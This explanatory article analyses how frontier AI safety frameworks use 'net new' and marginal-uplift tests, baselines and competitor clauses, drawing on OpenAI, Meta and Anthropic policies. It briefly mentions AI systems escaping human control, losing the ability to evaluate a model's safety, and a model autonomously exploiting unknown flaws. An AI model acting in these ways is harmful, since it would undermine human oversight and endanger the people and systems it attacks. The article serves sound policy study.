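# Net-New and Marginal-Uplift Tests in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

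## What net-new and marginal-uplift tests are

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds very capable AI models names the severe risks it will test for and the steps it will take when a model reaches a set level of danger. Most frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, large cyberattacks and, more recently, AI systems that escape human control. They leave out many other risks, and several companies use a comparison to decide which ones. Some include a risk only if it is "net new", which means roughly that nobody could cause the harm without AI. Some act on a model only if it adds enough to what people can already do, which is called its marginal uplift. Both tests require someone to describe a situation with AI and a situation without it, and judge the difference.

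### Safety frameworks and what they leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI published early frameworks in late 2023, and METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, published a primer on the idea at about the same time. This chronology is from the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey of how AI companies choose the risks they cover. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The survey is a good guide to what these companies do, but not an independent check on them.

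The practice spread after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a framework on severe risks before the next AI summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments are voluntary. Companies may define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or deployment setting. The text doesn't specify which risks every framework must cover or what to compare a model with. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies.

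So each company had to draw its own boundary. A general-purpose model can help with nearly any task that involves reading, writing or planning, and therefore can help a little with nearly any crime. Yet testing is expensive, and the measures in a framework are drastic and include withholding a finished model or halting work on an unfinished one. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) said it started from a short set of catastrophic outcomes it most wants to prevent, partly to avoid spreading its efforts across theoretical risks that its technology might never plausibly present.

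Severity alone is too broad a criterion for deciding which harms a company should test its models for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Well-armed states could kill thousands of people before language models existed, and they still can. A company that included every severe harm would have to test its models for harms to which they contribute almost nothing. Comparing each harm with what would happen without the model excludes those cases.

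### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total risk in a situation, whatever its causes. Take the risk that some group releases a pathogen next year: it depends on how many groups try, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. The baseline is the situation without the model in question. Marginal risk is what remains after subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model − risk in the baseline

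Uplift is the improvement in an actor's performance on a harmful task that comes from access to the model. Researchers can measure it in an uplift study, which gives one group of people the model and a control group only the baseline resources.

Evaluators can report uplift as a difference (the success rate with the model minus the rate without it) or as a ratio (the rate with the model divided by the rate without it). The two measures can rank the same results differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises the success rate on a very hard task from one in 10,000 attempts to ten in 10,000. The ratio is 10, but the difference is only 0.09 percentage points. If the model raises the success rate on an easier task from 40% to 60%, the ratio is only 1.5, but the difference is 20 percentage points. A company that acts whenever a model doubles the success rate would act only on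 the hard task, while one that acts on a gain of five percentage points would act only on the easier one.

Risk also depends on the harm from each success, which neither figure includes. If each success at the hard task kills a million people, a thousand attempts with the model cause 900,000 additional expected deaths. If each success at the easy task kills two people, a thousand attempts with the model cause 400 additional expected deaths.

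Net new is the limiting case of marginal uplift. If nobody can achieve an outcome without AI, its baseline risk is zero, so its marginal risk equals its absolute risk and any ratio to the baseline is undefined. Net new is a cleaner test than uplift only if the baseline is zero, which depends on how narrowly the company describes the outcome. For example, a lone amateur may be unable to build a weapon that a state can already build.

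The size of a marginal risk depends on what the baseline contains. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems and might include, for example, only the tools people had in 2021. A post-AI baseline includes the models already on the market, among them open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A model that adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 can add almost nothing to those available last month.

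### Admission, thresholds and safeguards

Companies make the comparison at three separate points, and each point has different consequences.

Admission decides whether a framework covers a risk. OpenAI has five criteria: the risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate in its effects or irremediable. A capability that creates such a risk becomes a Tracked Category, which OpenAI tests at each deployment that the framework covers. Meta's four criteria in 2025 were much the same but left out "measurable". If a risk fails to meet the criteria, the framework does not require the company to test for it, however dangerous a particular model turns out to be. The company may still address the risk elsewhere, and OpenAI keeps a list of Research Categories for capabilities that concern it but do not yet qualify.

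Once a framework covers a risk, the company must decide when a model is dangerous enough to trigger action. For this threshold decision, the comparison concerns the model itself. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Meta's 2025 thresholds were based on threat scenarios, its term for descriptions of how someone could bring about a catastrophic outcome. If a model gave significant uplift towards such a scenario, Meta would not release it until the company had reduced the risk.

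A company can make the comparison again when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This type of provision is called a competitor clause. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

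The Frontier Model Forum described how its six members handled the comparison as of June 2025. The table groups those descriptions by the point at which the comparison is used and adds information from OpenAI's and Meta's own texts. Meta has since revised its framework.

| Developer | Point of use | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Admission, threshold, safeguards | Tools such as those of 2021 for admission and for the High biology threshold; another developer's released system for safeguards |
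| Meta | Admission, threshold | Existing tools and resources, which on the Forum's reading include other frontier models |
| Anthropic | Threshold, safeguards | The situation in 2023 for the threshold; another developer that has reached or is about to reach the same threshold for safeguards |
| Google | Safeguards | Other widely available models, and the protections that other developers adopt |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models |
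| Amazon | Threshold | Publicly available research and existing tools |

These differences can lead companies to treat the same model differently. Suppose a new model helps a novice make a known biological weapon, and an equally helpful rival model is already on sale. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers this risk and would rate the new model High, because it measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. The rival matters only later, when OpenAI decides whether it may relax its safeguards. Microsoft's baseline includes the rival, so Microsoft might find no uplift worth acting on. Someone who objects that "marginal risk" lets a dangerous model through therefore has to specify the step at which a company considers marginal risk, or they may be criticizing a rule the company doesn't have.

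The Forum's survey uses "marginal risk" inconsistently. In one part, marginal risk is a feature of any risk that suits a framework. In another, a "marginal risk assessment" is the alternative to a fixed historical standard, so the term covers only comparisons with a moving baseline. Under the definition above, a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, also yields a marginal risk.

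### The case for the test

The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features, the first of which is "heightened marginal risk". The model must create heightened risk and be "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools", such as search engines. The Forum says a model could do this by giving more people a dangerous capability, for instance by enabling people with little skill to build chemical weapons that only well-resourced states could build before, or by introducing an entirely new category of risk. The other features are severity, a credible path to extreme harm, and effects that are immediate or irreversible. The Forum uses these features to describe where frameworks are most useful and does not say that frameworks must exclude other risks.

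The simplest argument for the test is that a safety team has limited time and few outside experts, so work on a risk that AI hardly changes takes them away from one that it changes a lot. This is persuasive, but it supports ranking risks by how much AI adds to them rather than dropping those at the bottom.

A second argument for these tests is that they are fair to the developer and its users. If a student can find a fact in any university library, a model that refuses to state it prevents nothing and hinders every chemist and nurse who asks for good reasons. Meta made a similar point in 2025 when it said that its approach avoids ascribing too much risk to a model merely because some capability is present. The usual reply is that a model does things a library does not, such as answering follow-up questions and finding the mistake in a failed procedure. If that help matters, though, a good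 uplift study will detect it, because the control group will do worse with only the library. The disagreement is over whether companies run good studies and what they let the control group use.

Supporters also argue that marginal risk is easier to measure than absolute risk, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. If attackers make *n* attempts a year, each succeeds with probability *p*, and each success does harm *h*, the absolute risk is *n* × *p* × *h*. Nobody has reliable figures for *n* or *h* when the event has never happened. If the model changes only the chance of success, from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then the risk with the model divided by the risk without it is *p*₁/*p*₀, and an uplift study can estimate both probabilities. But the model may also change *n*, because more people may try to build a weapon once it becomes easier. Even if it doesn't, the marginal risk is *n* × *h* × (*p*₁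 − *p*₀), which still contains both unknown figures. A study can easily measure uplift on a task, but estimating risk from that uplift takes judgement.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) comes close to this argument in places but does not make it. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record, so the Forum finds limits on estimated risk hard to apply and limits on capabilities more practical. This supports measuring what a model can do, but it does not settle whether to subtract a baseline. Meta conceded in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift. It used a process involving numerous experts to judge whether uplift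 was "significant", and senior decision-makers gave the final approval.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that if each company compares its model with whatever is already available, many small increases in risk can compound into a large one, which it calls "risk creep". A fixed historical standard avoids this problem, but it could hold back a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. The Forum left open which of the two standards to use.

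### From 2024 to 2026

In 2024 marginal risk, meaning how much a released model adds to what anyone can already do, was a central term in the debate over open weights. On 3 February 2025 Meta, which releases many of its models openly, made "net new" a condition for including a risk in its framework, and reserved its most severe threshold for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. OpenAI followed on 15 April 2025 with its own "net new" criterion, and noted that Meta's framework had informed its list of criteria. In April 2026 Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which the baseline for net new explicitly excludes general-purpose AI. Most of the threshold language now concerns whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. OpenAI's criteria may change as well. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in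 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after a new model, Astra, neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and placed Astra at the Critical level.

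## How scale, actor and cost decide which harms count as new

Meta and OpenAI both require a harm to be net new before their frameworks cover it. They have published three versions of this criterion, and all three begin with the requirement that the outcome "cannot currently be realized as described". The result depends on how specifically the company describes the outcome. People can already commit fraud, break into computer networks and make some biological weapons without AI, so none of these is new under a general description. Any of them can count as new if the company specifies how large the harm is, who causes it or how much they spend.

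### Three versions of the criterion

The table puts them in order of publication.

| | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that can make an outcome new | "i.e." scale, threat actor, cost | "including" scale, threat actor or cost | "e.g." scale, threat actor, cost |
| What people have in the comparison | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools and resources, for example those of 2021 | Existing tools and resources |
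| What they lack | Not stated | Frontier AI | General-purpose AI |
| Other criteria | Plausible; catastrophic; instantaneous or irremediable | Plausible; measurable; severe; instantaneous or irremediable | Same as in 2025 |

In the top row, "i.e." means "that is", so on a strict reading Meta's 2025 list was complete, and an outcome could be new only in its scale, actor or cost. "Including" and "e.g." leave the list open, so a company could also call an outcome new because it happens faster. Meta may only have been clarifying its wording, since two of its 2025 cyberattack scenarios already included attacks that took a short time. OpenAI's "or" suggests that one of the three details is enough, while Meta's slashes leave this unclear.

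A risk must also be plausible, meaning that someone can trace a causal pathway to the harm. Meta further requires at least one scenario along that pathway that it can simulate. The risk must be severe, which OpenAI defines with figures for deaths and damage, while Meta requires "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible" effects without giving a figure. The harm must be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

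OpenAI includes a whole area of capability, such as biology, if one risk in it meets these criteria. Meta applies them to each outcome separately, so the wording of each outcome matters more.

OpenAI's 2025 wording still seems to be in force, despite the rewrite the company announced in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the framework dates back to 2023, but the list of criteria arrived with the April 2025 version. The company's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was milder than the headlines. It promised to "evolve" the framework and described changes to monitoring, alignment and the isolation of models during training, but did not mention the criteria for admitting a risk. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described further new processes,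 including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework by then.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. This definition does not require the harm to be net-new. OpenAI uses the document alongside the Preparedness Framework, which it called "the foundation" of its approach when it published the new one (OpenAI, 2026). A harm that OpenAI leaves out of the Preparedness Framework as not new may therefore still fall under the Frontier Governance Framework.

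### From an outcome to a test

Most developers define danger by what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls capability thresholds the most common kind for biosafety. Meta instead works backwards from the harm, which it calls an outcomes-led approach.

Meta begins by naming a catastrophic outcome, such as enormous losses from scams. Its staff, with outside experts where needed, then work out the causal pathways that could produce it. A scam might run from finding victims, through winning their trust over weeks of messages, to taking and laundering their money. Next, the staff write a threat scenario in which someone uses a model to follow that pathway. From the scenario they derive the enabling capabilities, which a model must have for the scenario to work, such as running thousands of convincing accounts at once. Finally, they test whether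 a model has those capabilities and how far it would help someone carry out the scenario.

In 2025 Meta evaluated models in two stages. It first checked whether a model performed well enough on the enabling capabilities, and continued training if it did not. If it did, Meta tested whether the model would enable the scenario. Each scenario described an essential part of the pathway, so Meta reasoned that a model that could not get an attacker through that part could not be used to cause the outcome. This reasoning fails if the attacker can get through another way, for example by hiring a chemist for the hardest step and using the model for the rest. Since 2026 Meta has aimed to cover the whole pathway in its scenarios, and it looks at a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

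Meta argues for starting from outcomes because they change less than capabilities do. It will still want to prevent mass poisoning in ten years, whatever models can do by then. This argument is convincing for outcomes described in general terms, but less convincing for those whose description includes a price, because prices change.

### Working through the qualifiers

Fraud shows how much the added details matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a scam operation spends $200 on labour per victim, mostly for staff who write messages, and a model cuts this to $10. Labour to defraud a million people then costs $200 million without AI and $10 million with it.

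| Description of the outcome | What is possible without AI | Net new? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals defraud people | They do so already | No |
| Criminals defraud a million people | Possible for $200 million, if any group has that much | Doubtful |
| Criminals defraud a million people for $20 million, a tenth of today's labour cost | $20 million pays for 100,000 victims | Yes |
| A group with $10 million defrauds a million people | $10 million pays for 50,000 victims | Yes |

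The crime and the model are the same in every row, and only the description changes. Specifying a million victims helps the harm count as new, but a rich enough group could reach that many by hiring more staff. The outcome becomes clearly impossible without AI only when the description limits cost.

The harms that companies cover also depend on scale, actor and cost. OpenAI defines its High threshold as a significant increase in "existing risk vectors" and reserves its Critical threshold for threats with no ready precedent. The High threshold still fits a framework limited to net-new risks because the newness lies in who can cause the harm or at what scale. For biology, the new element is that novices could make known weapons, and for cyberattacks it is the number of attacks of existing kinds.

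Meta follows the same pattern. One of its outcomes is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, which is new because of who gets the weapons. Another is the development of biological weapons with novel capabilities, where the weapon itself is new.

A few risks count as new without such details. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement separately in 2025 partly because it considered the risk net new. That risk cannot exist without AI, and neither can the loss-of-control outcomes that Meta added in 2026, such as losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment. These risks meet the criterion almost automatically, so the debate is about whether they are plausible and severe.

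### How Meta describes fraud

Meta's list includes a scam outcome, Cyber 3. The 2025 version covered widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations from long-running fraud and scams carried out at scale. The threat scenario was a model automating an entire scam, such as "pig butchering", in which a criminal befriends or courts the victim online for weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. The model had to handle everything from grooming the victim to moving the money, for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market".

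Meta's 2026 outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams. The scenario is now a significantly larger scam operation in which AI automates tasks such as choosing victims, writing messages, inventing personalities, evading detection and moving funds. Meta joins these tasks with "and/or", so a model that automates only some of them could fit the scenario. The saving can be in cost or time, measured against what is feasible "within the ecosystem absent Frontier AI capabilities".

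The new version is broader in most respects. The 2025 scenario required end-to-end automation, so a model that writes all the messages but leaves the laundering to people would not have matched it, though it could match the 2026 one. The new comparison is harder to measure, however. An investigator can, at least in principle, find out what criminals charge each other for a scam service, but someone has to estimate what a scam would cost in a world without frontier AI. Meta also uses its terms inconsistently. The net-new criterion removes general-purpose AI from the comparison, while the scam scenario removes only frontier AI, which could leave older chatbots in.

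Neither version sets a number for "significantly". With the invented figures, a fall from $200 to $10 per victim surely qualifies, but Meta's wording is too vague to determine whether a fall from $200 to $150 does.

### Almost anything can be new at a lower price

This vagueness matters because a company can describe almost any improvement as a new outcome. Let *C*₀ be the lowest cost of causing a harm without AI and *C*₁ the lowest cost with a model. If the company defines the outcome as causing the harm on a budget *B*, the outcome is net new whenever *B* is at least *C*₁ but less than *C*₀. If the model saves any money at all, the company can choose such a *B*.

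If a weak model cuts the labour cost of defrauding each victim from $200 to $199, defrauding a million people costs $199 million. The cheapest way to do it without AI costs $200 million. An outcome described as "a million people defrauded for $199 million" is therefore net new, even though the model saves only half of one per cent. Saving time can have the same effect. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and news organizations in the United States and killed five people without help from AI. If a model saved such a person one week of preparation, "an anthrax attack ready a week sooner" would be net new.

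Each detail that a company adds to its description of an outcome makes that outcome harder to achieve without AI, or leaves it as hard as before, so extra detail can turn an old outcome into a new one, but never the reverse. On its own, the criterion excludes only harms that AI doesn't make cheaper, faster, larger or available to more people, and there can't be many of those.

A company can use the same freedom to leave a harm out. If it would rather not test for scams, it can describe them only as "fraud" and correctly point out that fraud is very old. Two companies could apply the criterion honestly to the same evidence about the same model and reach opposite results.

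### What limits the description

Frameworks do not apply the "net new" test alone. A severity criterion limits how small the described harm can be, and a stated actor limits which budgets can be assumed.

OpenAI's severity bar of hundreds of billions of dollars stops the company from choosing whatever scale suits it, because any much smaller harm falls below it. Suppose that each victim loses $5,000, another invented number. A million victims would lose $5 billion, far below the bar. To cause $200 billion in losses, criminals would have to defraud 40 million people, at a labour cost of $8 billion without AI and $400 million with the better model.

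Naming the actor settles which budget to assume. The plausibility criterion requires that the actor could cause the harm with AI, and the net-new criterion requires that the same actor could not do so without it. The outcome therefore passes both only if some actor can afford $400 million but not $8 billion, and such an actor plausibly exists. With the feeble model, the labour costs $7.96 billion. Calling that outcome net new would require a criminal group that can afford $7.96 billion but not $8 billion, and no one will be able to name one.

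This reply works if the company has stated a severity and an actor. OpenAI gives a figure for severity, and at the High level for biology it defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Meta's biological scenarios specify small cells of low or moderate skill and well-resourced groups of experts. Meta states the least about fraud, where redescription is easiest. It gives no figure for "significant financial loss", and its fraud scenario specifies no actor in either version, although Meta writes in both that its scenarios distinguish between high-skill and low-skill actors.

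A budget may also be the wrong limit for fraud. In the invented example, a group that spends $20 million without AI defrauds 100,000 people and takes $500 million from them, enough to pay for a second round 25 times as large. If money were the only constraint, such groups would soon grow enormous, so something else must hold them back, perhaps how many workers they can recruit or how much money they can launder. Meta seems to recognize this in 2026, when it attributes the current limits of scam centres to "manual bottlenecks". The number of victims each worker can handle would probably describe this harm better than its cost.

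Anyone reviewing a company's decision, such as an auditor or a regulator, should ask for the description in writing. It should carry a date from before the company evaluated the model, and it should include:

- the size of the harm in deaths, injuries or dollars, and the period over which it occurs;
- the actor's skills, numbers and resources;
- the estimated cost and time without AI, with the evidence and the range of uncertainty;
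- the limit on cost or time in the description, and which actors could cause the harm within that limit only with AI;
- for each harm that the company rejected as not new, the weakest actor and smallest budget that it considered.

A company is least likely to volunteer the item about rejected harms. A company that includes too many harms wastes some testing, and the results will show that, but if it wrongly rejects a harm, the framework requires no tests that could reveal the mistake.

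The date matters because a company can also change its descriptions partway through an assessment. Under Meta's 2025 framework, if a model appeared to enable a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophic outcome. If it found any, it would add new scenarios to the framework and reassess the model, which could then move down from the Critical threshold to High. That is reasonable if the barrier is real, but a reviewer needs both the old and new scenarios to check. Meta's 2026 table of thresholds does not include this step.

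Meta does not publish the full steps of its threat scenarios because it is still working out how to balance transparency with security. Security is a good reason to withhold the steps of a pathogen scenario, but it is harder to see what a scammer would learn from Meta's assumed labour cost per victim.

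## Choosing the baseline

Even a precise description of a harm does not specify what resources the people involved would have without the model. A novice who wants to make a weapon might have only a school education, or a good library, or last year's chatbot. A company cannot say whether its model adds a lot or a little until it picks one of these situations as the baseline.

### From unaided people to rival models

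*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) gives four examples of baselines: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. For misuse, it helps to divide these more finely and order them by how much help an attacker already has.

The lowest baseline is a person with no reference material. Almost no attacker works that way, so this baseline exaggerates how much a model helps a novice. Expert performance is a more useful baseline when the worry is that a model will replace scarce experts. Meta compares its models with human experts on professional-level hacking challenges, and one of its scenarios concerns software vulnerabilities that an expert team would need a month or more to find. A criminal group with such a model would not need to recruit that team.

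Comparing a model with textbooks and internet search shows whether it does more than repeat public information. That baseline was the obvious meaning of "without AI" until search engines began to answer queries with language models.

A company can also give the control group the tools that existed in a fixed year, such as 2021. Every later model is then compared with the same baseline, so a company can't make its model look harmless by waiting until others have released similar ones. But over time, the baseline becomes less like the world in which people will use the model.

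Existing AI models are the natural baseline for predicting what one more release will change. The narrowest version uses the company's own previous model, which helps the company decide whether its earlier safety work still covers the new one. Williams and colleagues give the example of the UK AI Security Institute's 2024 tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Similarly, when OpenAI derives a model from one it has already rated below its High level, it ordinarily requires no additional safety measures unless it has reason to believe that the new model's capabilities have jumped.

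The best open-weight model deserves separate treatment because any help it can give attackers will remain available. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies, and users with some technical skill can remove its safeguards.

A competitor's hosted model is a much less stable reference because the competitor can retire it, tighten its filters or ban a suspicious user at any time. Its value as a baseline also depends on how much help an attacker can actually get from it, which may be far less than the model is capable of giving.

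### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of novices who attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure succeed with no help, 5% with the tools of 2021, 12% with an existing model, and 14% with a new model. Suppose also that the new model's developer acts when its model raises the success rate by at least five percentage points. These numbers are invented.

| Baseline | Success in the baseline | What the new model adds | Verdict |
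|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 13 points | Act |
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 9 points | Act |
| Existing model, free to download and without working safeguards | 12% | 2 points | Do not act |
| Existing model, on sale with safeguards that hold novices to 6% | 6% | 8 points | Act |

A company that acted whenever a model doubled the success rate would reach the same four verdicts.

The bottom two rows concern the same existing model. If its safeguards work, the new model would be the first to give novices enough help to reach 12%. A company that tested its rival's abilities without safeguards, or looked them up in a benchmark table, would use the 12% figure and wrongly conclude that its own release hardly matters.

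The tools of 2021 and the existing downloadable model are both valid baselines, but they answer different questions. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts, 50 novices succeed with the tools of 2021, 120 with the existing model and 140 with the new one. If the existing model stays available whatever the company does, withholding the new one prevents 20 successes, which is the right figure for predicting the effect of one release. If neither model had ever reached novices, there would be 90 fewer successes, which is the right figure for writing a rule that every developer ought to follow. Much of the disagreement about baselines is about which of these jobs a safety framework should do.

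One novice in twenty already succeeds with 2021 tools, so this harm would count as net new only if the company described it by how often it occurs, for instance as 100 successes in 1,000 attempts.

### The baseline in each framework

The table gives the developers' own wording. Williams and colleagues collected the wording for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon in October 2025.

| Developer and version | Where the baseline applies | Baseline |
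|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High level for biology | "tools available in 2021" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High level for AI self-improvement | Its own researchers' "2024 baseline" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Novel chemical and biological weapons | "the best AI models as of 2023" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated AI research | The fastest sustained progress without significant AI contributions |
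| Meta, April 2026 | Uplift studies | "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models" |
| Meta, April 2026 | Cyberattack scenarios | What is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Security against theft of a model | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Overall risk assessment | "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models |
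| Amazon, February 2025 | Weapons and cyberattack thresholds | "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search" |

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology because it wants to know what AI as a whole has done for novices, and a 2024 baseline for self-improvement because it wants to know whether research is speeding up. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's researchers presumably had AI coding assistants by 2024, so this baseline is not a pre-AI one.

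OpenAI gives no baseline year for cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to scaling up attacks, and "existing" could mean the bottlenecks of April 2025 or those on the day of the test. The difference matters if another company's model has removed those bottlenecks since April 2025. The Critical level has no baseline. *Path to Astra* places Astra at this level because, with the right tools, the model can discover and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This would be true even if other companies sold models that could do the same.

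Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, states a baseline for only one of its two weapons thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons covers models that would let a well-funded team do work for which it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The threshold for known weapons covers models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anthropic names no baseline year for it. For AI research, Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without much help from AI.

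Meta's baselines are the least consistent. To decide whether a harm is net new, it compares against a world without general-purpose AI, but in its uplift studies the control group has existing AI models. With the numbers above, Meta could count the risk of novices making weapons as net new and then find that a new model adds only two points to it. That is coherent if Meta wants to know first whether AI contributes to a harm and then whether this model does. But Meta does not specify which existing models the control group gets or whether their safeguards are switched on, and in the example those details change the result from two points to eight.

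The baseline for the cyberattack scenarios is also ambiguous. Meta defines frontier AI as a highly capable general-purpose model "that we are developing for deployment". On a literal reading, the ecosystem "absent" such models excludes only Meta's unreleased models and still includes everything its competitors sell. Most readers would take the phrase to mean a world without anyone's frontier models. Meta could clarify this in a sentence. It plans to publish results for a "reference class" of comparable models, its own and other companies', alongside those for each new model, which would let outsiders redo the comparison with a different baseline.

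Microsoft's wording is the clearest example of a moving baseline. Amazon's baseline could be moving too. Its only example of an existing tool is internet search, and Williams and colleagues say only that the phrase "might include other models". xAI had a framework in October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not list it among those that refer to competitors' models. Google DeepMind (2025) has since updated its framework, adding a new kind of threshold called Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains on 17 April 2026.

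### Difficulties of a frozen baseline

A baseline of 2021 tools is hard to recreate. Search engines now often show answers written by a language model. The organisers of a study can block those answers, supervise the participants and take away their phones. They can't easily remove the guides and forum posts that people have since written with AI's help, unless they give the control group an archived copy of the web, which is slower and less complete than the live web. They also can't remove what participants have already learned from AI. A biology student who has spent three years asking a chatbot to explain her mistakes will be a more capable novice than her counterpart in 2021.

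Some AI tools were also available in 2021. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model, in 2020, and Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in July 2021. Neither could coach a novice through a laboratory procedure, so 2021 is still a reasonable stand-in for the period before useful chatbots. But a strict reader could argue that a 2021 baseline gives the control group access to both tools.

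Conditions other than the tools also change. Suppose that firms selling synthetic DNA start to screen orders more strictly, and success rates fall to 3% with 2021 tools and 9% with the new model, so the model now adds six points. A company that reused the 5% from its old trial to avoid paying for a new control group would calculate only four points and wrongly conclude that the model was below its five-point threshold. Reusing old results can also overstate the uplift. If someone invents a cheap machine that does a difficult step, and only the group with the model gets to use it, the company will credit the model with the machine's effect. OpenAI's wording fixes the tools at 2021 but doesn't mention other conditions, so the cleanest reading is that the control group should use 2021 tools and face today's obstacles.

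A company can avoid recruiting a second AI-free control group by linking two trials. If an earlier study found that people scored seven points higher with the existing model than with 2021 tools, and a new study finds that the new model adds two more points, the estimated total uplift is nine points. This works only if both studies use the same task and similar people under similar conditions. The sum is also less certain than either result alone, and each study added to the chain increases the uncertainty.

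Finally, a frozen baseline will eventually stop being useful for distinguishing between models. Once ordinary models all far exceed what people could do in 2021, they will all cross the threshold, including models weaker than one that anybody can download. The rating will still be accurate in the sense that these models are dangerous by 2021 standards, but it will no longer help a company decide where extra protection would do the most good.

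### Difficulties of a moving baseline

With a moving baseline, the control group can use whatever people really use, so testers don't need to archive the web or confiscate phones. Its main weakness is that the verdict depends on the order of release. In the example, the new model adds nine points if it comes out before the existing one but only two if it comes out afterwards, with the same abilities. A company that wants a lenient result therefore has a reason to let another company release first. Any model it releases this year also becomes part of the baseline for next year's model, so a series of modest steps may never trigger the threshold.

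The company also has to test other developers' models as thoroughly as its own to know what the baseline includes. An attacker may get much more out of an open-weight model through further training than an evaluator does in a brief test. If the evaluator underrates the existing model, the new one seems to add more risk than it does. An evaluator who relies on a rival's advertising overrates the existing model and so underestimates the added risk.

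Baselines can fall as well as rise. If the existing model in the example were a hosted one with weak safeguards, and its owner shut it down, the new model's contribution would rise from two points to nine without any change to the model itself. A company that had relied on the smaller figure would need to reassess a product it had already released. This is a strong reason to count open-weight models more heavily than hosted ones when setting a moving baseline.

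OpenAI combines the two approaches. It sets its biology rating against a fixed year and considers other developers' models only when deciding on safeguards. This keeps the rating stable and lets the safeguards respond to events, but the approach depends heavily on how carefully OpenAI makes the safeguard decisions.

### Competitor clauses

Williams and colleagues found references to competitors' models, some of them implicit, in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025. In Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks, other models are at most part of the baseline for measuring uplift. A competitor clause goes further, because it applies after the developer has found that its own model calls for strong safeguards.

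OpenAI's clause, section 4.3 of its Preparedness Framework, applies when another developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, so a rival's unreleased model could trigger it. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, then meet the three conditions already mentioned: no meaningful increase in overall risk, a public acknowledgement, and safeguards that stay more protective than the rival's. It must also share information to support its claim about the safeguards.

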